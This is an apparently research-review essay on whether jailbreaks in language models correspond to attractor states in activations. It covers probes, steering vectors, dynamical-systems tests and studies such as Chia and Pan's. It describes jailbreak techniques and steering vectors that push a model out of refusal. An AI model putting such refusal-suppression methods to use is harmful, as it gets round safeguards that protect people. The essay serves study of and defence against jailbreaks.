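# Attractor states and latent subspaces in language models: whether jailbreak states can be found and pushed

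## Language-model activations, jailbreaks and steering vectors

A large language model converts text into numbers, transforms them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. The numbers computed at each layer are the model's activations. Developers train most of the models they release to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to comply anyway. Because the model computes activations before it produces an answer, they may differ between a run that is about to end in compliance and one that is about to end in refusal. Someone with access to the activations might be able to detect or change that difference.

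In *Probing Latent Subspaces in LLM for AI Security*, Chia and Pan (2025) propose that a model's activations settle into a "safe" or a "jailbroken" state. They treat these states as attractors, a concept from neuroscience for a set of states to which a system returns after small disturbances. They argue that a few directions in activation space, a latent subspace, are enough to tell the two apart, and that adding the right vector moves the model from one to the other. Judging this proposal requires knowing how activations arise, where researchers read them, and what it means to add something to them.

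### From a prompt to the next token

Llama 3.1 8B, which Chia and Pan also used, is a Meta model with about eight billion trained parameters. When a user sends it a question, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, according to a configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). An embedding matrix holds one row of numbers for each token, and that row becomes the token's starting vector. The vector has 4,096 numbers, or dimensions, and passes through 32 layers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

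Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions: at a given token it computes a weight for that token and each one before it, and mixes their vectors according to those weights. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, go through both in detail, but for present purposes the important thing is what happens to the output. Neither block overwrites the token's vector. Each adds its result to it. The running vector that collects these additions is the residual stream, a way of looking at transformers that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In symbols:

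h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Here h(l) is the activation after l layers, and F is what the next layer's two blocks compute from it. F has different weights in every layer, so the model applies 32 different steps. Because attention mixes positions, F at one token also depends on the vectors of the tokens before it. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) accounts for this by using h(l) for the vectors of the whole text at once. The last activation is the embedding plus the sum of what the blocks in every layer contributed.

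A normalisation step also rescales the vector to a standard size before each block uses it, so a component's effect depends on its length relative to the rest of the vector and hardly at all on its absolute length.

After layer 32 the model normalises the vector at the last position once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score z for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

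p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over all tokens u

A program then draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next token. The draw is usually random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal in one run and an answer in another, even though the activations at the end of the prompt are identical.

### Why researchers read the last token

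The 32 layers produce 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers for each token, so a 500-token prompt produces about 65 million. The total varies with prompt length, which makes prompts awkward to compare. Researchers therefore want one vector per prompt and layer, and most take it at the last token of the prompt, just before the model produces its first output token.

Chia and Pan read their activations at the last position in the prompt. Attention in these models only runs backwards, so a token in the middle of the prompt has no access to what comes later. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that only the last position has access to the entire input, and that the model computes the first output token from it. Anything the model has computed about the prompt as a whole should therefore be present there. Fernando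 and Guitchounts (2025) also used this position in *Transformer Dynamics*. They took two readings in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, one before the attention block and one before the feed-forward block, which gave them a path of 64 vectors for each text.

This vector, commonly called the model's "state", contains less than a state in physics, which includes everything needed to work out what happens next. When the model generates its second and third words, attention also draws on the vectors at all the earlier positions. Two prompts could therefore, in principle, have the same last-token vector at some layer and still lead to different answers. The vector is a compact summary taken at one moment, and experiments are needed to find out how much of the coming response it already determines.

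### Refusals, jailbreaks and who decides which is which

After its first round of training, a language model continues any text it is given, harmful or not. Developers then fine-tune it, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. As a result, the model declines requests that violate the developer's policy, sometimes with an explanation. It generates these refusals the same way it generates other text, and the tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. Many companies also add external filters.

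Jailbreak prompts exploit the fact that this tendency is learned and incomplete. Some wrap the request in a role or a fiction, others append strings of characters that look like nonsense and that an automated search has found to work. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, list safety fine-tuning, filters on the input, filters on the output and monitors of the activations among the existing defences, and note that attackers who know the defence can aim at it directly. (Chia and Pan speak of "prompt injection" where most authors would say jailbreak. The first term more often refers to instructions hidden in material that a model processes on somebody's behalf.)

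Researchers label an activation vector "safe" or "jailbroken" based on the response that follows it, because the vector itself carries no such label. They run the prompt, and a judge, who may be a person but is now usually another language model, decides whether the response complied with the harmful request. They then apply that verdict to the activation that preceded the response. Chia and Pan used this method. Their prompts came from a public collection that already had labels, but a prompt that jailbreaks one model may fail on another, so they ran the prompts through their own copy of Llama and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge the results.

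Both of Chia and Pan's groups consist of attempted jailbreaks. Their "safe" examples are the attempts that failed, so the comparison is between successful and failed jailbreaks, not between harmful and harmless requests. The judge, GPT-4o, also makes mistakes. Chia and Pan report that its verdicts varied a good deal on ambiguous responses, and a wrong verdict puts an activation in the wrong group. Some of the error in any such study also comes from random token sampling, because the same prompt can lead to different outcomes. If a prompt leads to a jailbroken response in six runs out of ten, its last-token activation is still identical in all ten, so a classifier that reads only that activation can label at most six of them correctly.

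### Probes

The usual instrument for finding out whether activations contain some piece of information is a probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations with known labels. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout. A linear probe computes

ŷ = g(W h + b)

where h is the activation, W and b are numbers learned from the labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction such as "jailbroken" or "safe". With two classes W amounts to a single direction in activation space, and the probe checks how far along that direction an activation lies. Other methods also look for informative directions, among them principal component analysis (PCA), which ignores the labels, and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses them.

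A probe can reach high accuracy on its training examples even when the labels are random. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can split up to 4,097 points into any two groups, provided the points are not specially arranged. Researchers therefore need to test the probe on prompts outside its training set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, also recommends a control in which the same kind of probe is trained on random labels. The difference between accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones, which the survey calls selectivity, gives a better idea of what the activations contain.

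But even a probe that passes these tests only shows that information is present. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) makes this the central objection to the method, since the probe and the model are separate systems and the model may not use what the probe finds. For example, if the successful jailbreak prompts in a collection tended to be longer than the failed ones, a probe could do well by detecting length, even if whether the model complied depended on something else. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats probing as a way to generate hypotheses that other experiments must confirm.

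Conversely, a probe can miss a signal that affects the model's output, as a harmless case from Kulumba and colleagues illustrates. They studied a model of the same size and architecture as Llama 3.1 8B whose developers had planted a three-word Latin phrase in its training data. When the phrase follows an English text, the model continues in French. Linear probes trained to distinguish French from English recognised ordinary French sentences at every layer, but through most of the middle and later layers they classified text with the Latin trigger as English, switching to French only at the very end. The trigger was nevertheless affecting the activations throughout, since corrupting the activation at the last position prevented the switch to French at every layer the team tested. They suggest that the signal is orthogonal to the usual French direction, but the evidence for this is weaker because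 they found no stable French direction in the layers where the signal was best hidden.

Probes can still be useful for defence, because a monitor that reliably flags dangerous runs is worth having even if the property it detects doesn't cause the danger. But a probe's success shouldn't be taken as evidence of how the model works.

### Adding a vector

To learn whether the model uses a direction, a researcher has to change the activation along it and see what happens. The simplest way is to add a steering vector v while the model is running:

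h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. A common way to compute v is the difference in means, which is the average activation over one group of examples minus the average over another. When the groups are prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers, the result is the refusal direction. A direction found by a probe can also serve as v. Nothing else about the run changes, so a consistent change in the responses must come from the push.

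The residual stream makes it possible to say what the push does next. If F is the computation of the following layer, then the difference between the pushed run and the normal one, a single layer further on, is

αv + [F(h + αv) − F(h)]

The first term is the vector itself, which addition carries forward unchanged. The bracket is the layer's reaction to it, which could reinforce the push, redirect it or cancel it, and the formula alone does not determine which. The size of the push also matters because of the normalisation step. Fernando and Guitchounts found that activations grow over the layers, so a push of fixed length makes up a smaller share of the activation when it is added at a later layer.

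Besides pushing activations along a direction, researchers can remove the component along that direction or copy it from one run into another (activation patching). Removing a component tests whether the behaviour depends on it, while adding one tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. A direction can pass either test and fail the other. Barez and colleagues add that a removal with no visible effect proves little, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

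Ferrando and colleagues warn that crude interventions, such as replacing an activation with zeros or noise, can take the model outside the range of activations it normally produces, where its behaviour is weak evidence of how it works in ordinary runs. A large steering vector carries the same risk. If a model stops refusing when one is added, it may have moved into a jailbroken state, or the vector may have damaged the computation that produces refusals along with many others. It helps to compare the result with the effect of a random vector of the same length, and to check that the model still answers unrelated questions sensibly. Barez and colleagues regard successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism, since one vector can affect several features at once and may fail on other prompts or models.

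### Four questions

Chia and Pan's proposal contains several claims that can be true or false independently of each other.

- **Are there states?** Two groups of activations with different averages are not yet two states. For that, activations would have to come back after a small disturbance, or at least stay near where they were, and showing this takes a different experiment from training a classifier.
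- **Can they be separated?** Here the issue is whether a few directions distinguish activations that precede jailbroken responses from those that precede safe ones, on new prompts, and by something more relevant than topic or length.
- **Does pushing change behaviour?** A vector that moves dots from one cluster to another in a plot has done nothing of interest unless the responses change too, and change more than they do under a random push.
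- **Does the push stay local?** The layers after the intervention might absorb it, pass it on or amplify it. Passing it on is what the additive residual stream does by default, so a difference that survives to the last layer is weak evidence of a new stable state.

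## What it means for activations to settle into a state

Chia and Pan describe their safe and jailbroken states as "semi-stable" and suppose that a barrier separates them. These terms come from the study of dynamical systems, where they have exact meanings. Khona and Fiete (2022), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define a dynamical system as a set of variables and the rules for how their values change over time. The values at one moment are the system's state. An attractor is the smallest set of states towards which all nearby states eventually flow. The simplest kind is a stable fixed point, a single state that the rules leave unchanged and that neighbouring states approach.

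### Two rules, one with attractors and one without

Take a single number x and apply the same rule to it again and again:

x becomes x + 0.3(x − x³)

The rule leaves x unchanged when x − x³ = 0, so the fixed points are −1, 0 and +1. Each step multiplies a small distance from a fixed point by roughly the slope of the rule there, so the slope determines whether x stays nearby. The slope is 1 + 0.3(1 − 3x²), which is 0.4 at −1 and +1 and 1.3 at 0. If x starts at −0.9, its distance from −1 falls from 0.1 to about 0.049, 0.022 and 0.009 over three steps. Near 0, small distances grow by about 30 per cent per step, so even the slightest disturbance sends x away.

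A step that brings nearby points closer together is a contraction. The step contracts around −1 and +1, so both are attractors, and each has a basin, the set of starting points from which x ends up there. The two basins meet at 0. Suppose x is resting at −1 and a push moves it to −0.2. It then moves to −0.26, −0.33 and −0.42, and after ten steps it is back to −0.98. If the push moves x to +0.2 instead, x goes through the same values with the opposite sign and ends up at +1.

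The rule moves x downhill on the curve V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2, which has valleys at −1 and +1 and a barrier between them at 0, a quarter of a unit higher than the valley floors. After a push from one valley, x returns to it unless the push carries x past 0. A push can also be too large to move x to the other valley. If it takes x from −1 to 2.5, the next step moves x to −1.44, and x then returns to −1. From starting points beyond about 2.77, the values grow without limit.

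Now compare a second rule:

x becomes x + c

where c is some fixed number other than zero. If somebody pushes x by an amount d, it will be exactly d away from where it would otherwise have been after one step, after ten and after a million. The slope is 1 everywhere. There is no state to which x returns and no threshold, and a push twice as large has twice the effect. Yet an observer who only checked whether the pushed and unpushed runs still differed later on would find a perfectly lasting change.

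Chia and Pan made a check of this kind by pushing activations at one layer. The shift remained visible in the layers after it, while a random push produced little change, and they suggested that the push might have moved the model into a stable altered state. But because the residual stream is additive, a shift in any direction that later layers do not respond to carries forward unchanged, as it does under x + c. The contrast with the random push suggests that later layers treat the two directions differently, but they would also do so if they amplified one more than the other, without any attractor. Persistence therefore does not distinguish x + c from a rule with an attractor. Testing whether small pushes fade while pushes past some threshold end in a different place would distinguish them.

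### Attractors in networks of neurons

The attractors that inspired this work arise in recurrent networks, whose units feed their outputs back to one another. A neuron's activity decays if nothing sustains it. According to Khona and Fiete, attractors other than silence form when strong positive feedback offsets this decay for some patterns of activity, and the connection weights determine which patterns.

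A Hopfield network is the standard example. In its basic form every unit has the value +1 or −1. The network stores a pattern by strengthening the connection between units that have the same value in it and weakening the connection between units that differ. Each unit then repeatedly takes the sign of its weighted input:

s(i) becomes the sign of Σ W(i,j) s(j), with the sum running over the other units j

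The weights are symmetric, so unit i influences unit j as strongly as j influences i. Because of this symmetry, the network has an energy, −½ Σ W(i,j) s(i) s(j), that never rises when the units update one at a time. The state therefore moves downhill, as x did on the curve V. If the network starts from a damaged copy of a stored pattern, it usually restores the original, provided it isn't storing too many patterns.

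An attractor can also be a continuous set of states, such as a line or a ring. In the brain's head-direction system, each position on a ring of states represents a direction the animal may be facing. Activity pushed off the ring returns to it, but activity pushed along the ring stays at its new position, because every point on the ring is equally stable. Over time, pushes along the ring add up to a drift. Because the effect of a push depends on its direction, testing a single steering vector is not enough to determine what kind of attractor a system has, or whether it has one.

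Chia and Pan took their picture of attractors from experiments in which mice have to remember a choice for a few seconds. While a mouse waits to lick left or right, activity in the anterior lateral motor cortex, a frontal region, moves towards one of two end points, one for each side. In an earlier experiment on this region, neuroscientists briefly disturbed the activity with light. It usually returned to the end point it had been heading for, but occasionally it went to the other one, and the mouse licked on the wrong side. Both the return and the occasional switch are signs of a pair of attractors.

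Chia had worked on the same region before turning to language models. In Chia, Tan and colleagues (2023), *Emergence of cortical network motifs for short-term memory during learning*, a rod brushed the whiskers on one side of a mouse's face for a second, and after a two-second delay the mouse had to lick on that side. The team treated the two choices as attractors whose basins meet at a saddle point, which corresponds to 0 in the rule for x. They trained artificial recurrent networks to reproduce the activity of 807 recorded neurons, gave them a half-second distracting input, and counted how often the decision flipped. The decision flipped less often in networks that also received activity reconstructed from the parietal cortex than in those that received it from a touch area, and it flipped more often as the team cut connections to the parietal input. The flip rate thus measures stability,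 though in networks fitted to the recordings rather than in the mice. To follow the decisions, the team projected the activity of the whole population onto the axis that best separated left from right choices. Chia and Pan later took a similar approach when they searched for a low-dimensional axis between safe and jailbroken responses.

Neurons are noisy, and noise can eventually move a system out of an attractor. Neuroscientists call a state metastable when activity stays in it for a while and then moves on. *Spiking attractor model of motor cortex explains modulation of neural and behavioral variability by prior target information* uses the term for transient states of coordinated activity across groups of neurons. "Semi-stable" probably means something similar. In a language model, however, randomness enters only when the token is sampled.

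### Depth and generation

Chia and Pan argue that language models "operate similarly" to these cortical circuits. But feedback maintains the activity in the circuits, and a transformer processing a prompt has no feedback from later layers to earlier ones. Fernando and Guitchounts, who also treat activations as a system that evolves from layer to layer, acknowledge that transformers lack the built-in dynamics of recurrent networks.

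Before looking for an attractor in a transformer, one has to decide what counts as time. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) distinguishes two options. A vertical trajectory follows one token through the layers of a single pass. A horizontal trajectory stays at one layer and follows the newest token as the model generates text.

If we treat depth as time, Llama 3.1 8B takes 32 steps, each with a different rule, and then stops. A system whose rule changes over time is called non-autonomous. The textbook definition of an attractor doesn't apply directly here because it describes long-run behavior under a single rule. A vector that the first layer leaves unchanged may be far from any fixed point of the second. We can still measure whether a stretch of layers brings activations closer together, and by how much, but the result describes only those layers, not long-run behavior.

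Generation is closer to the biological case because it is recurrent. The model applies the same weights at every token, and its output becomes part of its next input. Attractors in the ordinary sense can therefore exist here. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) cites a study in which repeated paraphrasing settled into two-step cycles. Refusal might work in a similar way, since opening with an apology makes further words of refusal more likely.

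But the state is then much larger than one activation vector. Jaca and colleagues define it as the hidden vectors of an entire window of tokens, and follow the newest one for convenience. In *The Geometry of Thought*, a preprint from the company Scrivly.AI, Anderson (2026) also notes that the computation depends on all the previous tokens, but follows only the final-layer vector from token to token. He measured the cosine similarity between successive movements of this vector, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. The average was about −0.4 in every domain and at both model sizes, and he concludes that the vectors zig-zag instead of flowing smoothly towards attractors. This is weaker evidence against attractors than it sounds, because points scattered independently around a fixed centre would give about −0.5. A zig-zag of this size is therefore compatible with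 vectors that stay in one region the whole time.

Chia and Pan followed their push from layer to layer, so their measurements concern depth. The mouse's memory, which lasts for seconds in a network with fixed connections, is more like word-by-word generation. A model could have something like a jailbreak attractor across layers but not across generation, or the reverse. For example, the layers might pass a push along passively, while the first few words of the response determine whether the rest complies or refuses.

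### Contraction from one layer to the next

For a vector of 4,096 numbers a single slope is not enough, and a matrix called the Jacobian takes its place. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes when input j changes slightly. If δ is a small push, then

δ(l+1) ≈ J(l) δ(l)

where J(l) is the Jacobian of the step that follows layer l. Because that step adds its output to its input, J(l) is the identity matrix, which leaves every push unchanged, plus the Jacobian of what the blocks compute. To shrink a push, the blocks therefore have to write something that opposes it. In the rule for x, the added term 0.3(x − x³) has a slope of −0.6 at the two attractors, and 1 − 0.6 gives the 0.4. Jaca and colleagues calculated the Jacobians of the separate parts of a transformer and report that attention and the feed-forward blocks tend to enlarge small disturbances, while normalisation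 and the residual connections work against this.

When a system applies one rule repeatedly, a fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian there is smaller than 1 in size. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it does not change.) This test fails when the rule changes from step to step. Suppose one step turns the vector (a, b) into (2b, 0) and the next turns (a, b) into (0, 2a). Each step passes the test because its only eigenvalue is zero, but a perturbation of (0, 1) becomes (2, 0) and then (0, 4), which is four times its original size. A claim about contraction across the layers of a transformer should therefore rest on measured distances or on the product of the Jacobians, not on each layer's eigenvalues.

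Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, adapt the idea of a basin to changing layers. Their subject is hallucination, the production of fluent but false text, and they propose that some false answers arise when activations drift towards a default state that hardly depends on the prompt. For each layer they define a reference point μ(l), the average activation over prompts with almost no content, such as "Hello". The centre thus moves from layer to layer. A layer is radially contractive in some region if, for every h in it,

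‖f(h) − μ(l+1)‖ ≤ α ‖h − μ(l)‖, with α smaller than 1

where f is the computation of the layer and the double bars stand for length. If a block of layers satisfies this with the same α, an activation that enters within a distance r of the centre will be within αᵏ r of it k layers later. Finite depth makes the value of α important. Over 32 layers, a factor of 0.9 reduces a distance to about 3 per cent of what it was, which for practical purposes is convergence. With 0.98, more than half of it remains.

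Cherukuri and Varshney also derive a version for continuous attractors, in which pushes away from a surface of meaningful states decay and pushes along it persist. Their derivation applies the Jacobian of one layer repeatedly, but a forward pass uses each layer once, so the result carries over to a real model only to the extent that neighbouring layers behave alike. They also appeal to a known mathematical relationship between transformers and Hopfield networks. One attention step resembles one Hopfield update, but a Hopfield network settles by repeating that update, and a forward pass does not repeat a layer.

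Contraction cannot hold everywhere in a useful model. If every layer brought all activations closer together by a factor of 0.9, only 3 per cent of the original difference between two prompts would remain at the end, and the model would predict almost the same next token for both. Cherukuri and Varshney make this point and conclude that contraction has to be local. Contraction everywhere would also rule out separate safe and jailbroken attractors, because by Banach's fixed-point theorem, a rule that contracts the whole space has exactly one fixed point. Two attractors can coexist only if the rule stretches distances somewhere between them, as the rule for x does around 0.

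A jailbroken model still answers the user's question, so its activations have to preserve the topic, the language and much else. A jailbreak state could therefore hardly be a single point. It might at most be a preferred value along a few directions, with the rest of the vector free to vary. Cherukuri and Varshney have a definition that fits this case, which applies the inequality above only to the part of the vector that lies in a chosen subspace. Under that definition, Chia and Pan's hypothesis would be that one coordinate, running from safe to jailbroken, behaves roughly like x in the first rule, while the rest of the vector holds the other information.

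### Iterated function systems

Chytas and Singh propose a different formal model. An iterated function system is a finite collection of contractions f₁, …, f_N that all act on the same space. One round applies each of them to a whole set of points S and pools the results:

𝓕(S) = f₁(S) ∪ f₂(S) ∪ … ∪ f_N(S)

This combined step is the Hutchinson operator. Starting from any non-empty, closed and bounded set, repeated applications converge to the same set S*, which satisfies 𝓕(S*) = S* and is the attractor of the system. S* is a single point if there is only one contraction, but it can be intricate with just two. For example, the maps x/3 and x/3 + 2/3 turn the interval from 0 to 1 into two pieces, each a third as long, then four, then eight, and the limit is a fractal called the Cantor set.

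Chytas and Singh conjecture that the layers of a language model act like such systems, with a separate attractor for each concept. They were led to this by the observation that activations for differently worded prompts on one subject end up close together at certain layers. To make it workable, they replace all the layers up to that point with one simple map, applied several times:

φ(v) = M v + t

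M is a matrix that shrinks every vector, t is a fixed vector, and the attractor is the point v* where v* = M v* + t. M, t and the number of repetitions are chosen so that the map brings the initial embeddings of a concept's prompts as close as possible to the activations the model produces.

The fit assumes contraction, since it only allows matrices that contract. A good fit would show that a contraction can imitate what the model does to those prompts, but other maps might imitate it equally well. M has nearly 17 million entries (4,096 × 4,096), so the map also needs testing on prompts not used to fit it. Each concept also gets its own map, whereas the real model applies the same layers to every prompt, once each and in a fixed order. The separate maps therefore leave out whatever in the real model sends prompts about different concepts to different attractors. This matters for jailbreaks,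 where the question is how two similar prompts end up in different states.

The collage theorem, a result from this theory, could still be useful in a network of finite depth. If one round moves a set by no more than a distance ε, and every map shrinks distances to at most s times their original size, with s < 1, then the set lies within ε/(1 − s) of the true attractor. A single round is therefore enough to bound how far a cluster of points is from an attractor. The bound is looser when the maps contract weakly. With s = 0.9, it is ten times ε.

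### Tests for an attractor claim

Khona and Fiete require that states gather in a small part of the space, that they return there quickly after a disturbance, and that the set of states persists over time, under different conditions and after the input that selected one of them has gone. These criteria were hard to meet in animals. As Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) note in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, the difficulty of disturbing specific neurons long held back direct evidence for continuous attractors in mammals. Researchers who work on language models can change any activation they like and repeat the run exactly, so there is less excuse for leaving the disturbance out. Khona and Fiete also point out that a network without feedback can correct errors in a few steps, which means that even a successful return shows error correction first and an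 attractor only if the other signs are there too. For a jailbreak state, the tests would look like this:

1. The claim should say whether time means depth or generation, and over how many steps the supposed settling takes place.
2. The state should occur without any intervention. *Revealing and reshaping attractor dynamics in large networks of cortical neurons* applies the same reasoning to spontaneous brain activity, which ought to land in the basins occasionally if they are real. In a model, activations before jailbroken responses should gather in the same region for prompts of different topics, styles and lengths, and a pushed activation should end up there too.
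3. Small pushes should fade. This requires pushes in several directions, including the one from safe to jailbroken, and a comparison with the undisturbed run on the same prompt. Because activations grow over the layers, the distance should shrink relative to their length and preferably in absolute terms as well. Fernando and Guitchounts tried a drastic version of this, in which they moved activations to distant points and watched whether they came back.
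4. Larger pushes should have a threshold. As the strength increases, the activations at a later layer should at first hardly change and then jump. The rate of refusals is not enough to show this, since the softmax function turns a steadily increasing score into an S-shaped curve of probabilities even if nothing in the layers has a threshold.
5. Both states should resist. If a slight push moves the model from jailbroken to safe but only a strong one moves it back, the jailbroken state has a shallow basin or none.
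6. In generation, the change should outlast the push. A researcher would add the vector for a few tokens, stop, and see whether the model goes on complying. If the vector is present at every token, continued compliance may only reflect continued pushing. Even after it stops, the words already written remain in the context, so a control run should give the undisturbed model the same opening words. If that run continues in the same way, the text is holding the model in place, and there is no need to assume a hidden state that does so.

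## Evidence for semi-stable states in language models

Most research on attractor-like behaviour in language models concerns ordinary text, topics and factual errors. Some researchers disturbed activations and observed what happened next. Others found clusters of activations and inferred that the model had settled into them.

### Thresholds between two prompts

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved activations gradually from one prompt's value to another's. Let A and B be the last-token activations of two prompts after the first layer. The team ran the rest of the model from points on the line between them,

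A + α(B − A), with 50 values of α from 0 to 1

and measured how far the activation after the last layer ended up from its value in the undisturbed run on the first prompt:

d(α) = ‖G(A) − G(A + α(B − A))‖

Here G stands for all the layers after the first. If the model responded evenly, d would rise in a straight line. For pairs such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" at the end, d in Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, stayed nearly flat, jumped, and then flattened again. For more similar pairs, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", d rose almost in a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that activation space contains stable regions, where small changes hardly affect the output, and that similar prompts share a region while dissimilar ones lie in different regions.

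They repeated the measurement with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median curve was steeper in larger models. It was almost straight in networks with random weights and bent into a step as training went on. When they intervened after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the jump was smoother but still there. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

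The regions also seem large. Along the line between two dissimilar prompts, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer's feed-forward block changed sign, yet the output jumped only once. The jump therefore doesn't come from a single unit switching on.

This is good evidence of a threshold. The softmax function can't have produced the jump, because the team measured d before that step. Normalisation is also an unlikely cause, since the untrained networks normalise their activations too but showed no jump.

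It is less clear whether small pushes fade. Janiak and colleagues divided d(α) by d(1), the full difference between the two outputs, so each curve ends at 1. Suppose that A and B are one unit apart and that the outputs are 50 units apart. If the residual stream carries a push of 0.2 units to the last layer unchanged, the push is 0.4 per cent of the full difference, so the curve looks flat even though the push has not shrunk. A flat stretch therefore shows that later layers barely react to a push, but not that they undo it, as they would near an attractor.

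The straight lines are also ambiguous. The team takes a straight line in a trained model to mean that two prompts share a region, but an untrained model, which they say has no regions, also produces a straight line. They also found that similar and dissimilar prompt pairs differed less in the larger Qwen2 models.

It is also unclear what these regions represent. After one layer, the last token's vector probably still depends mostly on the last word, and the illustrative pairs differ only in that word. In the 1,000 unrelated pairs, the team replaced only the vector at the last position, so the other nine tokens still came from the first passage. Part of the plateau may therefore be error correction, in which the model identifies a word from a slightly corrupted vector. That is very different from a decision to refuse or comply.

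### Do displaced activations return?

Fernando and Guitchounts tested for a return more directly, in an experiment they describe as teleportation. They ran 1,000 passages from Wikipedia through Llama 3.1 8B, pooled the activations from all depths, and used PCA to find the two directions along which these varied most. These directions define a plane. The researchers laid a grid of points over it, typically ten by ten, and replaced the activation at layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31 with each of these points in turn:

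x = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + μ

where z₁ and z₂ are the coordinates of the grid point, v₁ and v₂ the two directions, and μ the average activation. They then compared the path through the remaining layers with the path in an undisturbed run.

After a replacement at layer 7, 15 or 23, the paths came closer to the undisturbed path and varied less among themselves. After a replacement at layer 0, they often ended far from the undisturbed path, and layer 31 was worse still. Of the published experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing that activations return after a disturbance. The result does not fit the paper's abstract, which places the attractor-like behaviour "in the lower layers". Recovery was poor at the lowest layer and good at layer 23, so "middle layers" would be a better description.

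All of this evidence comes from a single prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." The line is a refusal by the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but Llama only processed it as input, so the result doesn't show how the model itself refuses requests.

The method also removes nearly all the information about the prompt from the activation vector. Every grid point lies in the same plane, so replacing a vector with a grid point resets the other 4,094 dimensions to their average over all passages and layers. The researchers looked for recovery in the same two dimensions, where a path could return while the rest of the vector stayed far from its normal value.

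The recovery could also be explained without an attractor. If the vectors at earlier positions keep their original values, attention can restore the displaced vector by copying information back from them. This would take several layers, and few if any remain after layer 31. (Fernando and Guitchounts call it the penultimate layer, but if the count starts at 0 it is the last of the 32.) The poor result at layer 0 may have to do with the small activations there. Relative to their normal size, a grid point far from the centre is a much larger disturbance than the same point in the middle layers.

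Their other measurements give little sign that the activations settle. An activation approaching a fixed point should take shorter and shorter steps, but the steps became longer with depth, most of all in the last third of the model. The direction of the vector did become steadier, but this is partly because the vector grew, and a step of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. When the researchers plotted each dimension's value against its rate of change, they found loops, about 10.7 per dimension over the 64 readings, and these often spiralled outwards. They compare the loops to unstable periodic orbits, which are cycles that a system leaves after a small disturbance.

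Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such drastic replacements may not reveal how a model responds to subtler changes. Jaca and colleagues shifted a token's starting vector very slightly and measured the size of the resulting difference at each layer. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and they repeated the measurements on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The difference grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly constant through the middle of the network, and shrank in the last few.

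In the middle layers, the difference was proportional to the original push. A power-law fit gave an exponent of 0.993 ± 0.007, where 1 means that doubling the push doubles its effect. Pushes of this size therefore neither faded nor met a threshold in these layers, although teleported activations recovered best there.

The two results can both be right. An activation placed far outside its usual range may move back towards it even though small differences within the range persist. Chaotic systems behave similarly. In the Lorenz system, a set of three equations derived from a model of convection, paths that start far away end up in a bounded region, but neighbouring paths inside the region move apart. Evidence that activations return to their usual range is therefore not evidence of separate states within it, which are what matter for a jailbreak state.

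### A weak pull in trained models

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, estimated contraction directly, but in statistics about whole documents. For each of 96 long documents they computed two numbers at every layer:

u = ‖δ‖² / √tr(C²)

d = (tr C)² / tr(C²)

Here δ is the difference between the document's average token vector and the average over the other documents, C is the covariance matrix of the document's token vectors, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The number u is large when a document stands out clearly from the others, and d is the effective number of directions in which its token vectors vary. If they vary equally in k directions and not at all in the rest, d equals k.

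In eight trained models from five families, these two numbers, u and d, entered a small region by about 11 per cent of the way through the layers and stayed there. Their later values centred on u = 1.08 and d = 117. In most of 156 runs with random weights, the numbers drifted away, either towards a collapse of the differences between tokens or towards noise.

To find out whether the trained models merely passed through the region or were held in it, Song and colleagues fitted an equation of motion. Let x be the pair of numbers on a logarithmic scale and v its change from one layer to the next. Then

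v(t+1) = a v(t) + f(x(t)) + noise

where a measures how far the previous step carries over and f is the average pull at a given position. In trained models, the pull near the centre pointed inwards from all sides. Differences there shrank at a rate of 0.011 per layer, whereas in the untrained networks they grew at a rate of 0.022.

This is weak contraction. At 0.011 per layer, about 70 per cent of a difference remains after 32 layers, and the team's uncertainty interval runs from 38 to 85 per cent. At a typical position, the pull was only about half as strong as the noise. The equation also assumes that all layers act the same way on the same values, which is only approximately true.

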